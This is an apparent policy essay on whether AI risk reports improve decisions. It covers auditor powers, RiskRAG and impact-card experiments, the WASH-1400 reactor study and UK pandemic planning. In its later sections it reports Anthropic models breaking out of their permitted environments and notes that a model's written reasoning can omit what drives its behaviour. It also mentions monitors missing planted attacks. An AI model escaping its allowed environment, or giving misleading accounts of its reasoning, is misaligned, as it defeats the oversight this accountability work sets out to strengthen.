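Giving auditors the power to inspect records would probably help most. METR did not review the February chapters on chemical and biological weapons. An auditor could have found the gap in the weapons screening by randomly sampling conversations from Anthropic's logs and checking whether the filter had screened each one. If 1 in 1,000 conversations had bypassed the filter, a sample of 5,000 would have had a 99% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

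Members of Congress have already found that they can learn little by asking. Their follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, listed questions that the company had failed to answer fully, including whether it could confirm that its models' three known break-ins were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. An auditor could have searched the transcripts without waiting for the company to do it.

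A law could also require companies to respond to each serious finding before they go ahead, and let someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic accepts part of this idea. Its policy says the best way to apply its safety recommendations across the industry is probably to have third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though each company can still choose its own and negotiate the terms.

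Giving auditors legal powers could make companies less open with them. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and the two teams shared a chat channel. A company facing an auditor who could punish it might send every answer through its lawyers. One way to limit this would be to keep voluntary reviews for difficult scientific judgements, such as whether a model can hide its goals, and give auditors legal powers over plain facts, such as whether a filter was running. A company has less excuse for getting such facts wrong, and an auditor doesn't need the company's goodwill to check them.

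## Do risk reports lead to better decisions?

Nobody has yet shown that risk reports on AI reduce harm. Researchers have run a few experiments on how people use such reports. We can also learn from two cases in older fields where governments relied on risk reports for years: an American study of nuclear reactors and Britain's planning for pandemics.

The belief that reports improve decisions combines four claims:

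| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Readers understand the report | Ask them how big the risk is, and compare their answers with the authors' estimate |
| They choose differently | Give the report to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' choices |
| They choose better | Do the same with systems whose flaws the researchers already know |
| Harm falls | Compare incidents over several years at similar companies with and without reports |

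Directors might understand a risk report and still ignore it. The report might also make them so cautious that they reject safe systems along with dangerous ones, which would change their decisions without improving them.

The last claim is the hardest to test because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a group of companies has ten serious incidents a year on average, and only five in the year after they start publishing reports. Even if the reports had no effect, there would be about a 7% chance of five or fewer incidents that year. Reports may also make companies look harder for incidents, so the count could rise even if the danger falls.

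### Experiments with readers

The experiments on verbal probabilities tested only whether readers understood the words. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) also looked at what people chose. Their system drafts a risk report for an AI model. It finds risks in the model cards of similar models and in records of past incidents, then adapts them to the new model. The report sorts risks by use, prioritizes those that have already caused real harm, and suggests remedies.

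In the first study, 50 developers wrote to their manager asking for approval to use a chatbot in hiring. They used the risk section of an ordinary model card for one chatbot and a RiskRAG report for another. On a five-point scale, they rated RiskRAG higher than the model card for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 versus 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 versus 3.08). About three-quarters preferred RiskRAG. The difference in how easy the two were to understand could be due to chance.

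These ratings are opinions, and a reader can find a report clear and still misread it. The developers also had instructions to ask for approval, so the study couldn't show whether a better report would have led any of them to reject the chatbot.

In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two models for describing photos on a website, and between two others for writing subtitles. They first chose from short descriptions. They then read about a real incident, such as a system that had labelled a Black couple as "gorillas", along with risk information on both models, and could then change their choice. Each person saw ordinary model cards for one task and RiskRAG reports for the other.

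Among developers, 82% changed their choice after reading RiskRAG and 76% after reading the model cards, compared with 70% and 62% of designers. Those gaps between the two reports amount to two or three people in groups of this size, and the media professionals showed no such increase. Everyone had also just read about an incident, which may explain much of the switching with both kinds of report.

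Three of the researchers scored people's explanations by counting the risks and remedies mentioned and rating the argument. Developers and designers scored significantly higher with RiskRAG. But a report that lists more risks and remedies gives readers more to repeat, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean they thought harder.

Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about the risks. Rao and colleagues link this to more cautious reasoning, and some participants described thinking more carefully. Confidence fell further with RiskRAG than with the model cards, but the extra drop was not statistically significant. Confusion may also explain some of that drop, since a few people struggled with the report's chart.

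The study could not test whether people chose better, because the researchers had deliberately picked models of similar quality, none of which was the right choice. That matters because RiskRAG makes mistakes, such as warning that one model might create misleading images when it could only read them. Nobody measured whether readers would notice such an error or reject a good model because of it.

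Several of the same researchers also tested a shorter document. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) had 235 people write emails for or against two supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read licence plates in the car park. Each person used a full report for one system and a short card for the other. Two researchers scored the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

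| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card clearly helped people write a better email in less time, and the compliance experts benefited as much as anyone. But the scores measured how clear the recommendations were and how varied the arguments were, so an email could score 5 and still recommend the wrong thing. On average, people spent less than ten minutes reading the full report and writing the email. A regulator with a whole afternoon might get much more out of the full report. Bogucka and colleagues do not want cards to replace full reports, and some participants found the card too simple for a complicated decision.

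No published experiment seems to have tested AI risk reports on ministers, regulators or company directors. Surveys such as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) measure officials' opinions of AI but not how they would respond to a risk report.

An experiment to test whether risk reports improve decisions would be fairly easy to design. Each official could decide whether to approve one AI system for a public service, and half of the officials would get a risk report on it. Half of the systems would have a serious flaw and half would be safe, so rejecting every system would be no more accurate than guessing. If officials got 50% of cases right without a report and 70% with one, researchers would need about 90 officials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

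### The reactor study and its summary

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study of the risk from American nuclear power plants. Its press release put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, according to a statement the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), later sent to Congress. In the release, the commission also said it had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments.

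According to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979), people widely quoted the study's plain-language executive summary as evidence that reactors were extremely safe. Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the summary, and the commission appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California. The group concluded that the summary described the study poorly and didn't adequately convey how bad an accident could be or how uncertain the probabilities were. Lewis told the commission that it was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a real summary.

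Lewis's group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the ranges around them were generally far too narrow. This was partly because the analysts couldn't put numbers on common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several safeguards. The analysts had also ignored or evaded some good criticism of their draft, and wrote so unclearly that reviewers had trouble following their reasoning.

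In January 1979 the commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still supported wider use of the study's method, which the review group had praised for mapping how accidents could unfold. Commission staff could use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

That distinction makes sense because an error common to two estimates cancels out when someone compares them. Suppose analysts estimate that one valve design is three times as likely to fail as another. If the true figures for both are ten times higher, the first design is still three times as likely to fail. An engineer choosing between the valves would make the right choice, but a minister who trusted the absolute figures would underestimate the danger by a factor of ten.

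The withdrawal also caused some confusion. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast, told viewers, fairly, that some of the government's reassurance about nuclear safety had been unfounded. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to tell at least one correspondent that it had not withdrawn its support for the whole study.

The summary had circulated for more than three years by then. An AI company could catch this kind of problem before publication by giving one group of outsiders the summary of a risk report and another group the full text. If the first group estimates the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 and the second at 1 in 1,000, the summary needs rewriting.

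The commission also told its staff to find out which past and pending decisions had relied on the study, so that it could judge whether those decisions were still justified. AI companies could do the same when they correct a rating. Anthropic's retroactive change to its weapons rating, for instance, matters most to anyone who had already acted on the old one.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

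When Matt Hancock became Britain's health secretary in July 2018, his officials gave him a note that seemed to state a risk very well. They described pandemic flu as the government's highest risk, with a 3% chance each year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century, and a "reasonable worst case" of 750,000 deaths. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes the note.

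The note clearly gave a 3% yearly chance of *any* flu pandemic and a figure of 750,000 deaths for the worst case, but it did not give the chance of the worst case itself. A minister could easily conclude that there was a 3% yearly chance of 750,000 deaths, although many pandemics would be milder.

The choice of scenarios did more damage. The national risk assessment of 2019 had two for infectious disease:

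| Scenario | Deaths | Other casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Flu pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Another new infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 |

Planners therefore had no scenario in which a disease other than flu became a pandemic. The health department had based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Its expert committee thought a similar outbreak was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. That warning should have been a reason to consider larger outbreaks, but the assessment treated the smaller scenario as representative.

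Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity for many more pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that no government can foresee everything, but argues that SARS and MERS, both coronaviruses, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

The flu scenario also left out the effect of countermeasures, because officials thought it too hard to predict. As a result, planners treated mass illness and death as inevitable and concentrated on coping with them. They gave little thought to large-scale testing and contact tracing, or to the side effects of a lockdown. Britain's economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and no risk assessment had examined that danger.

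A report on AI could make the same mistakes if it covered only the worst catastrophe and took the safeguards for granted. A minister also needs to know about less severe disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down hospital computers for a week. The report should also estimate how much each countermeasure would help. If an attack would disrupt 200 hospitals without backup systems and 20 with them, the minister has a reason to buy the backups.

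Hallett recommends giving less weight to likelihood, because it is hard to estimate and because unlikely disasters need plans too. Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act early in the outbreak because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. This is a good argument for preparations that would help in many emergencies, such as spare hospital capacity. But ministers can't ignore likelihood altogether, because no budget could cover every disaster they can imagine.

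Some people noticed the problems in time. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the risk assessment unevenly for prevention. He raised similar concerns twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, warned that the method did not properly capture how one risk could set off another. Hammond agreed that this was worth exploring, but the pandemic began before that happened. In Northern Ireland, the health department noted in its own risk register that the health service might be unable to respond to an emergency. The department did too little about it, and the inquiry heard that it lacked the resources.

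All of these warnings reached someone with authority, so better reporting upward would not have been enough. The warnings lacked a deadline and a person who had to fix the problem or explain why not. A risk report could provide both by listing each warning from the previous edition, the name of the person responsible, and what that person had done.

Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and it may never have existed. Any minister might have discovered the problem by asking to see a copy.

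Hallett wrote knowing which disease had come, and did not estimate how many lives a better assessment would have saved. The inquiry recommended a wider range of scenarios, and the 2022 assessment included more general pandemic scenarios. The UK government says it has since strengthened the assessment with more outside challenge, though only another emergency will fully test that.

### Paperwork, reassurance and publicity

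Reports can easily become routine paperwork. Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Only 14% mentioned any risks, and almost all of those had copied the text from other cards. About 1 card in 170 had an original risk section.

Defenders of risk reports can reply that hardly anyone checks most model cards, whereas reviewers and rivals read frontier developers' reports closely. Zvi Mowshowitz found almost everything in Anthropic's August report meaningfully new. The tenth edition may contain less that is new. A board could guard against the reports becoming routine by asking which decisions each one had changed. A report can be useful by confirming a sound plan, but if years of reports never change a decision, the company is probably writing them out of habit.

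A report can also reassure people without good reason, as the reactor summary did. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, notes that a company could choose the measure of harm or the margin of error that favours approval. It proposes fixing the decision rule before anyone reads the results. For example, a company might commit to delaying a release if its monitors miss more than 5% of planted attacks. If they then miss 7%, the company can't claim it had always considered 10% acceptable.

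A developer can still change the rule openly, as thezvi expects developers to do when a harmless-looking model crosses a threshold. But he also expects them to hold back an obviously dangerous model that hasn't technically crossed one, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions about releases so far. If he is right, those decisions depend mostly on the companies' judgement, though their reports may inform them.

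thezvi also complains that the August report several times concedes a version of his objection and then keeps its original conclusion. Even the review by Claude, which took 24 minutes, found one section "more reassuring than the full record", as The Next Web reports. Anthropic published the criticism, but a busy reader might see only the section.

Finally, publishing a risk report makes a company look responsible, and a warning about how capable its models have become also advertises them. But a report that serves the company's interests can still be accurate. A better sign of honesty is whether it includes facts the company would have preferred to keep quiet, such as the missing weapons filter in Anthropic's case.

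Such admissions changed Mowshowitz's mind about periodic risk reports. He had been sceptical, but wrote in August, "It turns out I was wrong." Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, including the existence of Model 2, and had explained its thinking in detail. This is good evidence that a well-informed outsider can learn from a risk report, but weaker evidence that reports improve decisions, because Mowshowitz doesn't decide what Anthropic releases. His approval also depends on the assumption that the company hasn't silently left out the worst.

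### A legislator who wanted more

On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress sent Anthropic 17 questions about its models' break-ins, in a letter published by Casar's office. Anthropic answered on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of the questions. He also called OpenAI's answers about its own incident insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

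Casar's main complaint was that Anthropic had not said how often a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment in the past year. He also wanted to know whether the company had told anyone about those events and which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

Anthropic published its August Risk Report between the two letters, but Casar didn't mention it in his second letter. His office may not have read the report, or may not have found answers to his questions in it. Either way, the fullest risk report in the industry seems to have been little help to a legislator who was looking for information about risk.

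In many of his questions, he asked for plain facts, such as counts, dates and logs. Someone deciding whether to call for hearings would find a sentence such as "models left their permitted environment 14 times in 3 million sessions, and we found 11 of the cases within a day" (with invented figures) far more useful than a rating of "low".

The lawmakers did make good use of Anthropic's published research. The company had blamed the break-ins on operational failures, because the models' written reasoning showed that they believed the internet was simulated. In their August letter, the lawmakers pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. In September Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed" (quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its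 cyber incidents*). By then it had also rerun parts of the transcripts and examined the models' internal workings.

Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in on 9 September, a week after Casar's second letter. But the company says it found the missing transcripts in August, while gathering material to share with METR (Anthropic, 2026). Preparing for an outside review had exposed a gap in its own search. Casar's letters may have added to the pressure, but there is no way to tell how much.

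Anthropic also decided who could look more closely. On the day it disclosed the fourth incident, it promised the organisation that had reviewed OpenAI's incidents "wide-ranging access". But Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Casar gave Anthropic until 15 September to answer in full, but a letter from members of Congress can't compel a reply. A congressional committee could subpoena the logs, but it would then need staff who knew how to read them.
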